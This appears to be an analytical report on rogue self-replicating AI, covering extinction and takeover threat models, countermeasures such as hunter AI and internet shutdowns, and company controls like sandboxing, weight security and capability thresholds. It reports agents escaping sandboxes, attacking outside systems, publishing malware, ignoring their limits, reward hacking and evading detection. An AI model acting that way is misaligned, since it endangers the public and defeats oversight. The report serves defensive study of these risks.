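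The pathogen result is the least certain of the three. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand Vermeer thinks necessary. His article calls pandemics a "plausible extinction threat", which is somewhat stronger than the study's conclusion.

Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, even if people had to move to the poles. The team was more worried about much stronger greenhouse gases, which last for hundreds or thousands of years. An AI system would have to organise their production on an industrial scale while hiding this from international monitors.

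According to the team, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that extinction would be plausible only if somebody or something deliberately sought it, and that even then the obstacles would be large. It also noted that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Mass death could therefore lead to extinction later, even if no single event killed everyone.

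These findings are more worrying than Vermeer's reassuring article suggests. The team expected to find no extinction threat, but it accepted one as a threat and could not rule out another. In both cases, though, the study is better evidence that extinction is physically possible than that an AI system could cause it.

The finding that extinction would have to be deliberate seems to conflict with the older argument that an AI system might kill everyone as a side effect of making paperclips, but the difference is partly one of wording. A system whose only goal was making paperclips might still decide to kill everyone because people could switch it off, and it would then have the objective that RAND's team had in mind. Extinction would be a true side effect if, for example, a system that controlled most of the world's industry used up the land or water people need. The team did not examine that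 case.

### What a list of known routes can show

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that the RAND team had given no reason why advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. It said the team was trying to predict the plans of something vastly more intelligent than its members. Such an AI might use a method the team had not considered.

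Some readers of the post were not persuaded. One replied that even a superhuman system would have only a limited set of tools, and asked the critics for an example of a strategy the team had missed. The same reader thought RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and answered it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly complains that people mostly discuss extinction risk vaguely, without giving the steps by which current systems could become a catastrophic threat.

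The critics are right that extinction could be possible even if every known route were ruled out, since one workable unknown route would be enough. The reader's answer also has some force, because an unknown route would still have to obey physical limits. It would have to reach people on every continent, including those who hid, and it would take materials, energy and time. RAND's four requirements are therefore more useful than its list of routes, since most of them would probably apply to a method nobody has thought of. Defenders can make factories harder to take over and officials harder to deceive, even if they don't know what the attacker plans to do next.

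A more intelligent system might meet those requirements in ways people don't expect, and no list can rule that out. But no evidence could count against the claim that "it would think of something", so anyone who relies on it should at least say which obstacles greater intelligence would remove and which would remain however intelligent the system was. For example, intelligence could help a great deal with deception, but it would help less with shortening the time it takes to build a factory.

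The critics' other objection, which is stronger, is that an AI system would not have to kill everyone to take control, because conquerors usually win by showing that resistance is useless. Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of 9 million and was followed by the Dutch surrender. Once in control, the AI system could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. One of the critics added in the comments that it could even order some people to kill others.

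The Dutch example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. An AI system would need something to do the army's job, such as robots or people willing to enforce its orders. The critics suggest that it could manipulate people's beliefs, or steal money to hire them. Both are possible, but governing a hostile population for years would be much harder than paying a few people to do one job each.

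If a system could take control first, as this objection supposes, it would not need to hide its actions until the last person was dead, which RAND's team assumed was necessary. Someone would instead have to show that it could gain power over governments and armies and keep it. That depends partly on how many of those institutions already rely on AI, which is also the central concern of people who worry about gradual disempowerment.

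### Electricity, chips and repair

RAND's requirement that a system survive without human maintainers is a serious obstacle for now. People make the chips AI runs on, repair the buildings that house them, and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. In the pathogen scenario, the RAND team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to The Sociable. The system would then stop before reaching the last isolated communities.

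Without people, machines would stop working at different times. Many electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks without staff, but a computer with its own solar panels could run for much longer. Chips wear out more slowly than unstaffed grids fail. If a tenth of a system's machines failed every year and nothing replaced them, about half would still be working after six and a half years. A system that had secured electricity and simple repairs could therefore keep running for some time without a chip factory, and might use those years to hunt survivors or build what it lacked.

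An AI system's dependence on people protects them best if the system plans ahead and aims to keep running, since killing the people who maintain it would defeat its aims. It protects them much less if the system's goal doesn't require it to survive, as when somebody has released it to kill as many people as possible. Such a system might cause mass death before the power failed, but it would still have trouble causing extinction, because killing the last survivors would require machines that work after society has collapsed.

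A system that needs human labour doesn't need all of humanity. It could pay or threaten a small workforce to run a few power stations and data centres. That workforce would find it much harder to replace the most advanced chips, because making them takes specialists, materials and machines from many companies and countries.

So the protection is real but probably temporary. Companies want robots that can staff factories and maintain equipment, and each improvement makes AI a little less dependent on people. Nobody knows how long full independence would take, but it could take much longer than producing software that can outthink people, because factories and power stations are slow to build. A system able to plan that far ahead might cooperate until it no longer needed people.

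The clearest warning sign would be a group of machines that could generate its own electricity, repair itself and make its own replacement parts, including chips, without human help. Until that exists, people can stop many systems by withholding power, repairs or parts. Cutting power to one building is easy to justify. But the machines running a rogue AI might share a grid with hospitals, and cutting power to a whole country could kill many of the people the measure was meant to save.

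### Fighting a system that has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer considered what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and was about to cause a catastrophe. He assumed that the AI might be able to function without human maintainers. He included only methods that might work worldwide and that the United States could use alone at short notice, so he left out cutting power to a data centre, isolating part of a network, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. His results apply to a very late stage, and people might have better options against an AI that had spread less widely.

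His first option is to send specialised AI programs after the rogue system. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue AI and remove them.

Digital vermin would also take computing power from ordinary people and businesses. Their makers could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. Without a switch, people might defeat the rogue AI and be left with a second self-copying program they could not remove.

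Hunters would be more precise, but Vermeer sees a conflict between making them effective and keeping them under control. A hunter might need so much independence to beat an adaptable opponent that it became dangerous itself. Strict limits on its behaviour might make it too slow or predictable. But a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines, while its opponents could give the hunters entire data centres. If more computing power makes a hunter more capable, this could make up for the limits.

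Defenders might not have to find every copy if the rogue agents could multiply only in large groups, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options he examined, but calls this option highly speculative.

A global internet shutdown would try to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considered three ways of doing it:

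- **Stop the routing.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of the companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
- **Stop the address book.** The domain name system turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States. If they all stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day. Software that already knew the numerical addresses could ignore the whole problem.
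- **Disconnect the cables.** Workers could unplug the places where networks meet and the cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such meeting places, and private and satellite connections would remain. Vermeer thinks this would slow the traffic without stopping it.

A shutdown would do the most harm to copies that rely on a remote model, as most copies of the Toronto worm did. Copies that carried their own weights could keep running. None of the three methods would remove any copies, so people would still have to find them, and organise the search without the internet.

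The damage to everyone else could be severe. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run power and water all use the internet to some extent. The number of deaths would depend on which services failed and for how long. A shutdown could also interfere with hunter AI that needed the same connections to reach infected machines. Vermeer suggests using the hunters before the shutdown, which might reduce this problem but would give the rogue AI more time to spread.

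The last option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear weapon high above the ground. The pulse would create sudden voltages in wires, which might destroy the computers running the rogue AI, or at least the equipment that supplies their power.

Nobody knows how much equipment a pulse would destroy under real conditions. Ordinary building materials weaken it, and a metal-clad building without windows can reduce its strength tenfold, so large data centres might survive while the surrounding power grid failed. The strong part of each pulse also covers a fairly small area. In Vermeer's example, it would take about 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the Earth's land, and copies of the AI elsewhere might be untouched.

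A pulse would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. Even if they held back, people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight any surviving copies of the AI. A rogue AI with shielded robots or backups could end up better placed than before. For these reasons, Vermeer doubts that a pulse is a viable option, even as a last resort.

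### What officials lacked in RAND's exercise

A countermeasure only helps if someone knows whom to use it against. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how American officials might handle a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, in two-hour sessions. The participants played the senior officials who advise the President on national security.

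Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied a lot between runs. One had only officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts.

The scenario began after a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. One week later, investigators confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

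During that first week the participants disagreed about what to do, because the right response depended on the attacker.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to prevent further action, for example near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

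A mistake could make things much worse. If the United States mobilised against China, getting China's help a few days later would be very hard. Meanwhile, agents whose numbers doubled every three days would multiply about fivefold in a week.

The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that a week's delay is realistic. OpenAI took nine days after the attack began to connect it with its own agents, even though it was running them and had their transcripts. A government investigating from outside would have less evidence, and a hostile country might disguise its attack as the work of an uncontrolled AI.

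Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down infected vehicles, robots and infrastructure, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off selectively. Private companies own many of these systems, and some manufacturers are abroad. Participants also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, and many noted that most such experts work for AI companies.

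They lacked several other things that would be hard to arrange during a crisis:

- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
- communications that the agents had not compromised;
- an existing private channel to China for discussing rogue AI;
- a plan for tracking infected systems and shutting them down;
- a way of attacking the agents without causing even more damage.

In two runs, the participants also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Participants looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

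The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced people thought they would need. RAND wrote the scenario and decided that the agents would spread worldwide, so the exercise doesn't show that such an attack is likely. It also didn't test whether the missing capabilities would have worked. RAND plans further runs in which participants may have some of these capabilities, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If they still failed to contain the agents, preparation would look less valuable.

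### Why weak late measures make early ones more valuable

Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to defeat a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, and that preventing this situation was therefore extremely important. Early controls reduce the risk more when late measures are weak. For example, if there is a 1% chance that a rogue AI spreads worldwide and threatens catastrophe, and late measures fail nine times in ten, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9%. An early control that halves the chance of worldwide spread would lower that risk by 0.45 percentage points. If late measures failed only one time in ten, the same control would lower the risk by 0.05 points, one-ninth as much.

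This argument applies to any early control that works, but it can't be used to tell which ones do, and Vermeer did not compare them. The argument also depends on the catastrophe being possible, and someone who thinks the chance of worldwide spread is one in a million will find even a ninefold difference unimportant.

Some measures that people would use late have to be in place early. These include backup communications, manual controls for water systems, agreements between governments, and the emergency plans that Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examine in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Infrastructure also has to be protected early, and well enough to withstand a very capable attacker. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that this protection would help against a criminal, a hostile state or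 a power-hungry company using AI, as well as against a system acting on its own. Alignment research alone would not stop people from using an obedient system to do harm.

The local measures that Vermeer set aside may be the most useful if people find the system soon enough. Cutting power to one data centre or disconnecting one company does far less harm than turning off the internet, and could end an outbreak that had reached only a few places. If the number of copies doubled every three days, finding them ten days earlier would leave about a tenth as many to remove.

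## Early controls inside AI companies

The company that develops an AI system has controls that could prevent an escape but that nobody has once the system has escaped. It decides how to train the system, where to keep the weights, which computers the system can reach and when customers can use it. Each control has weaknesses, so companies combine several and hope that if one fails, another will work.

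### Training and auditing the model

Alignment training, which tries to give a model the aims its developers intend, is the only control here that stays with the weights when they are copied elsewhere. An aligned model on a stranger's server would still tend to behave well, unless somebody retrained it. Alignment training is therefore much more useful against an accidental escape than against a deliberate release.

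Developers can remove training tasks that reward cheating, such as the one in which OpenAI's research model took control of a machine to set the time of a post. They can also add tasks that reward good behaviour. Anthropic found that this reduced biased reasoning, which had let Claude Mythos 5 treat the real internet as a simulation. But the company could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, and it expects that keeping models from learning to cheat will become harder as they improve.

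Companies also audit models for bad behaviour before release. Anthropic's audits had found milder cases, such as Claude Fable 5 taking part in price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. They had not found anything as serious as the Mythos 5 incident, because no test had combined mixed signs of whether the internet was real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such a test, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

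Auditors can't rely on a model's own account either. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A single good result can also mislead auditors. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its mistake, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack.

### Keeping the weights inside

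Good security makes it harder for a thief to steal a model's weights and for the model to copy them out itself. Anthropic (2026) lists controls it began planning in 2024. Staff would get access to the weights only temporarily and with a colleague's approval, and most research tools would work without direct access. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders. These controls make research slower and less convenient, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to adopt fewer of them.

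Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out increasingly strict security standards. ASL-2, the basic standard, should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 should stop criminals and other attackers who don't work for a state, and ASL-4 should stop states. ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders because Anthropic thought the risks at that level didn't justify protecting against them. But a capable agent with broad access to a company's systems has many of the same advantages as an insider.

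*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical review of the policy's second version, objects that this version covered only security, while the first covered "containment", which included stopping a model from copying itself out. The reviewer concedes that the first version didn't really require this at ASL-3 either.

No company can yet promise to keep its model weights from the most capable governments. Anthropic (2026) cites RAND's judgement that stopping these governments' highest-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Even perfect security against weight theft would not contain models whose weights are already public, or stop unauthorised agents running on a company's own machines.

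### Isolating the tests

Some of the isolation failures of 2026 were simple mistakes and others were not.

| Tests | How agents reached outside systems | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | Through an internet connection that should have been off | A simple misconfiguration |
| OpenAI, July | By taking control of an internal service that supplied software to the agents | The design of the sandbox, and the response to early warnings |
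| UK AI Security Institute, July | Through internet access that the testers had deliberately provided | The limits on what agents could do with that access |

Claude needed no special skill to get onto the internet. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* attributes the incidents partly to a lack of filtering on outgoing connections. Developers can prevent this by blocking all outgoing traffic by default and checking from inside the sandbox, before each test, that the block works.

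OpenAI's problem was harder to fix. Agents that write and run software often need to download more of it, and the system that supplies it is a possible way out of the sandbox. A developer can copy everything the agents might need into the sandbox beforehand, but then the agents can't do tasks that need anything else. Isolation also makes tests less realistic, which is why the British institute allowed internet access.

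Even a simple mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, as Anthropic's earliest incident did for about seven months. Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual protections against hacking.

### Limiting what agents can reach and spend

A company can give each agent only the permissions it needs, a fixed budget, and no way to make payments or start other agents without a person's approval. Such limits can work even if the agent's aims are bad. In November, for instance, OpenAI disclosed scripts for secretly copying email. These would have been useless to an agent with no access to the mail system.

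Spending limits are easier to get around than they look. When Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number, it found a free email provider and published its malicious software anyway.

Clear instructions are an easy control to add. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. When the company reran the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But OpenAI's agents were given clear limits and many attacked Hugging Face anyway, so instructions can't replace limits the agent can't change.

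The main drawback of restricting agents is that it makes them less useful. A company that wants an agent to run a week-long engineering project has to let it use many systems, and a person who must approve hundreds of actions a day will probably stop reading them carefully. Companies therefore also monitor agents and try to block dangerous actions automatically. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its public products would have blocked the three incidents it has studied closely, but the tests ran without those filters.

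These limits are strongest while one company controls every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish that situation from two others. On a platform shared by several organisations, each can stop only its own agents and has to rely on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet there is no central authority. A company should therefore limit what its agents can do before they start dealing with other organisations' agents.

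### Capability thresholds

Before wider use, companies test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of one of its own entry-level remote researchers. A model that reached it would need ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned aims to an acceptable level. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

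OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what adequate safeguards would be. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

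Thresholds are useful because companies choose them before they know how much money a particular model could make. But they depend on tests that can show whether a model has reached them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the researcher threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In biology, its models passed most quick tests, and stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished.

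Anthropic gave this ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its policy that month. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the argument. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The third version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds public, nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic has since made smaller revisions, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

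Competition had already weakened the earlier commitments. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI could do so only if it announced the change, stayed more protective than the rival, and judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

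### How replication stopped being a gate

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that showed early forms of the ability to replicate autonomously. The second version, from October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more tests and faster preparation, but would not automatically require the stricter safeguards.

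Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that replication at the levels it had first considered did not justify ASL-3. It did not mention replication when it announced the third version. At about the same time, METR found that agents could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, far beyond the checkpoint. Anthropic had been applying ASL-3 safeguards to some models since May 2025, but mainly because of chemical and biological weapons.

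OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Replication had been part of a category called "model autonomy", which the company split up. It continued to track self-improvement, with thresholds and required safeguards, but moved replication to a list of subjects for further research. To be tracked, an ability now has to meet five conditions:

- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm;
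- tests can measure it;
- the harm would be severe enough;
- people could not already cause that harm with older tools;
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right.

OpenAI said its accounts of how replication would lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough. It also defined the replication category to exclude any harm that depended on an ability it already tracked, such as hacking. A worm that broke into other people's machines would therefore count mainly as a cybersecurity risk.

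Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the new framework for emphasizing replication more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical review, also welcomed the research list but called for stronger security, such as making it very hard even for staff to download weights. Other critics worried about replication in itself, because it could make almost any other harm harder to stop. They thought it was a mistake to prepare only for disasters that someone can already describe in detail. Some also complained that Anthropic had relaxed its rule without explaining what it had learned.

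The companies' case is strongest for weak models. A model that can copy itself, but can't make copies faster than it loses them, isn't much of a threat. Small open-weight models can also now copy themselves under favourable conditions, so delaying a company's model because it has the same ability would do little to prevent a worm built from an open-weight model.

This argument is much less convincing for the best models, whose weights are not public and whose copies would be far more dangerous. OpenAI's reason has also become weaker since April 2025, because Palisade and the Toronto team have measured replication directly, making it hard to maintain that nobody can test for it. Whether replication would lead to severe harm is still disputed. A threshold that combined copying, hacking and surviving attempts at removal would probably be more useful than the original one, because it would come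 closer to measuring whether a population of AI copies could sustain itself.

OpenAI has since extended its written rules with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties. It covers some models that only OpenAI's staff use, where the risk is that a model might get around oversight. But OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

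### Raising the number of agents gradually

Most of these tests measure what one agent or a small team can do. Crawley and Tanaka's equations suggest that a large group might sustain itself when a small one can't. They propose "population pacing", which means raising the number of agents gradually, and "ecological red teaming", which means measuring, at each group size, how much better the agents become at breaking into computers and adding members. A company would also estimate how many agents each success could add and how quickly defenders would remove unauthorised ones.

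The company would use these measurements to estimate the critical population, and would run fewer agents than that. It would need to repeat the measurements and the estimate for each generation of models, because more capable agents could have a lower critical population. Other researchers have tested groups of more than a hundred agents for problems such as collusion, but kept the group size fixed.

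Crawley and Tanaka point to a gap between the 16 agents in OpenAI's published hacking results and the roughly 10,000 it has run at once. Filling that gap could take a very large number of agent runs. In their main example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, and by the same formula 64 agents would succeed in about 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a company would need roughly 900 attempts with each group, or about 72,000 agent runs, just to measure the step from 16 to 64 agents. Tasks on which cooperation helps more would need fewer runs, but might be less informative about spreading.

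The tests could also be dangerous, because a company would have to put large groups of agents in a closed environment and ask them to hack. OpenAI was doing this in July when about 1,200 agents organised themselves. Population pacing therefore depends on good isolation. It would also not limit stolen copies run elsewhere. A cautious company would have to use fewer agents than its rivals.

### Pausing, and making a case for going on

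In 2026 both companies stopped some of their work. According to InfoQ, Anthropic suspended all its offensive hacking tests on 23 July and notified the affected organisations four days later. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI's pauses went further. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training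 only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is how testing before release should work. But withholding a model from the public doesn't stop it from escaping while staff are testing or using it.

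The pauses show that companies will give up some time and money after a serious scare. A few weeks may be enough to repair a sandbox, but probably not to solve a problem in how models learn. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and what counted as safe enough to continue.

A safety case could make the decision to continue training easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them. OpenAI has proposed requiring one before training continues, which is earlier than a release gate. A developer would then have to argue for the safety of an unfinished model, using tests that failed to predict what some finished models would do.

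OpenAI's framework gives an idea of what such an argument might contain. It lists five claims that could show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- the model can't carry out the harmful task on its own;
- it has good values;
- it follows instructions;
- people and other AI systems would catch it in time;
- it has no access to the means of doing harm.

The five claims are not independent. If they were, and each had a one in ten chance of being wrong, all five would be wrong in only one in 100,000 cases. The July agents worked for days without direction, attacked an outside company, ignored their instructions, went unnoticed until it was too late and got out of their sandbox. Training that rewarded persistence contributed to several of these failures. A convincing safety case would therefore need evidence that one safeguard is likely to hold even when the others have failed.

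### Which controls the doubters would also want

People who expect that an escaped system could be contained have good reason to support isolation, limited permissions and automatic shutdown, and would probably trust alignment training less. The Mythos 5 incident gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main defences belong at the systems an AI might attack. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour, but outside systems had already run it.

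For people who worry more about misaligned systems inside companies, keeping model weights inside the company is less important than audits, monitoring of internal use, and limits on what agents can do to the company's own systems. A safety case before further training would also address their concern better than a check before release, since the system they fear might never be released.

These controls would do much less to prevent the gradual handover to AI that some people expect. An agent that stays in its sandbox, follows every instruction and passes every audit can still take over work that gave people influence. Requiring a person's approval might slow this down, but only while companies are willing to pay for people who have the time and authority to refuse.

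## Early controls on devices, computing power and open-weight models

An AI company cannot switch off a copy running on somebody else's machine, but other people can make it harder for copies to multiply by changing the quantities that Crawley and Tanaka's equations describe. For agents that work alone, the population grows if the chance of success, *q*, multiplied by the copies gained per success, κ, is larger than the loss fraction, μ.

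Suppose 100 agents each make one attempt per interval. A fifth of the attempts succeed, each success adds two copies, and 30% of the agents disappear, so the population gains 40 and loses 30. Now suppose better passwords cut the success rate by a fifth, scarcer hardware cuts the copies per success by a fifth, and faster detection raises losses by a fifth. The population then gains about 26 and loses 36. With only one of these changes, it would still grow.

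| Control | Main effect | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Better passwords, closed ports and updates | Lowers *q* | Device makers, shops and owners |
| Identity checks on people who rent computers | Lowers κ | Cloud companies |
| Cancelling stolen passwords and keys | Raises μ | Account owners and the companies that issue the keys |
| Restricting infected customers' connections | Raises μ | Internet providers |
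| Identifiers for agents | Raises μ | AI developers, websites and online services |
| AI used for defence | Lowers *q* if it finds flaws, raises μ if it finds copies | Software makers and security teams |

### Making devices harder to enter

A worm has to complete several steps to spread, so making one step harder lowers its chance of completing them all. Clark reports that the worm in the Toronto experiment succeeded about 80% of the time at finding a flaw, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at starting a copy, which makes the success rate for the whole sequence about 37%. If better security halved the success rate for exploiting flaws, the overall rate would fall to about 19%.

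ABC Color's *Anthropic sugiere que la IA podrá autorreplicarse pronto sin centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October study of household devices, urged manufacturers and internet providers to raise security standards and get rid of default passwords. Engadget notes that the UK already bans easily guessable default passwords on connected devices. Such a ban would have blocked Mirai's main method but done much less against Kimwolf, which got in through an open port.

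Standard Android keeps this port closed unless the user opens it, volny.centrum.cz reports, so shops could help by refusing to sell boxes without Google's Play Protect certification. The evidence that this would work is indirect, because criminals choose the easiest devices and would look for others if these disappeared, though the others would probably be harder to break into.

Devices already in people's homes are a bigger problem. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Scripps News in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that the way to repair a home router is to "throw it away and buy a new one". *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* puts the number of devices that owners cannot easily update in the hundreds of millions. Even when a repair exists, many machines never get it. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) reports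 that the WannaCry worm, which spread in 2017, still attacks empty servers put online today.

Better basic security would also have helped against some of the most capable models. According to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the Claude models that broke into real organisations got in through weak passwords, reused login details and pages that did not ask for a password. But OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through a flaw nobody had known about, so good passwords would not have been enough.

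### Cleaning up infected homes

Anthropic suggests that internet providers look for unusual traffic, such as a download of several gigabytes to a streaming box, though a film can be just as large. Uploads might be more revealing, because a box that only plays films sends very little, while boxes running one model together must exchange data constantly. But providers could miss the kind of botnet Michael Bailey expects, in which most devices run only a small program.

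Once internet providers find an infection, they can restrict the customer's connection. When they did this for the Mirai malware, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customer, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). This is equivalent to about 17% of the remaining infections disappearing each day with restricted connections, and about 9% without notification.

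This difference could decide whether an AI worm spreads. A daily loss of 17% would be just enough to shrink a population that otherwise doubled every four days, while a daily loss of 9% would be enough only if doubling took more than about a week. Anthropic expects a doubling time of "days" for small models on household devices, so its estimate includes cases in which quarantine would stop the worm from spreading.

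An AI worm might be harder to remove than Mirai, which disappeared when the owner restarted the device. If the worm had saved its weights and startup instructions on the device, it could run again after a restart. Owners would also have to fix the weakness that let the worm in, or it could return the next day.

Anthropic concluded that people should prepare for a world in which such replicators are "here to stay". Schneier argues that people could stop a runaway AI because it runs on equipment that they can unplug. That is true of any machine that somebody has found, but a clean-up that removed 92% of a botnet of two million devices would leave 160,000. At 15 devices per copy, those could hold more than 10,000 copies of the larger model that Anthropic tested.

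Schneier also objects that asking device makers and internet providers to solve the problem lets AI developers avoid responsibility. He would make developers liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Device security would still be necessary, because a developer cannot recall a worm and a criminal who releases one may never be found.

### Checks on rented computers

An escaped system could rent powerful machines instead of relying on weak household devices. In tests described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, seven leading models of the time were good at using the websites of companies that rent out computing power, but had trouble copying themselves onto the machines and keeping their access. Asking customers for proof of identity would add an obstacle, and RepliBench found that models struggled with such checks.

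Good records of who rents each machine would help even if an agent got past the check. Suppose an agent rents 100 machines under five false identities, with 20 machines under each. If investigators find one copy and the cloud company can trace every machine rented under the same identity, the company can shut down 20 copies at once. Companies would need to share this information, because the agent could use the same false identity elsewhere.

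Checking only large orders would miss small systems, since Palisade's smaller Qwen model needs only one graphics processor. Checking every customer would catch more but would burden students and small businesses. A system could also look for the company with the weakest checks. But if that company is small, it might not have the capacity to run many copies, so strict checks at the large companies would still limit growth.

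Someone who released a system deliberately could rent its first machines in their own name. A system that escaped by accident would have to fool the identity check, find an accomplice or use another customer's account. The RepliBench result is now weak evidence that agents couldn't fool the check, because agents in the later British tests created false identities to pressure a stranger.

### Stolen accounts and unidentified agents

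Identity checks do little when the account belongs to a real customer. Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could steal API keys, which let programs use paid online services, and run more agents at the owner's expense. Criminals already break into other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spending limits, alerts about unusual use and keys that expire quickly would help. If a key lasted only a day, a copy that depended on it would have to steal another every day.

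An accident in the Toronto experiment shows that removing a worm's copies is not enough if any survivors can still log in. In one run, Guan and colleagues mistakenly packaged a file containing the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. Its copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one. That copy still had the passwords and sent them to its new copies, starting a second wave. Changing the passwords first would have made missing that copy much less harmful.

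Defenders also need to know which agents are supposed to be running. Reid and colleagues describe how agents that an organisation believes it has shut down could survive as a "shadow population", still using resources and acting in the organisation's name. An organisation can make this less likely by limiting how many agents it runs and how much they may spend in total.

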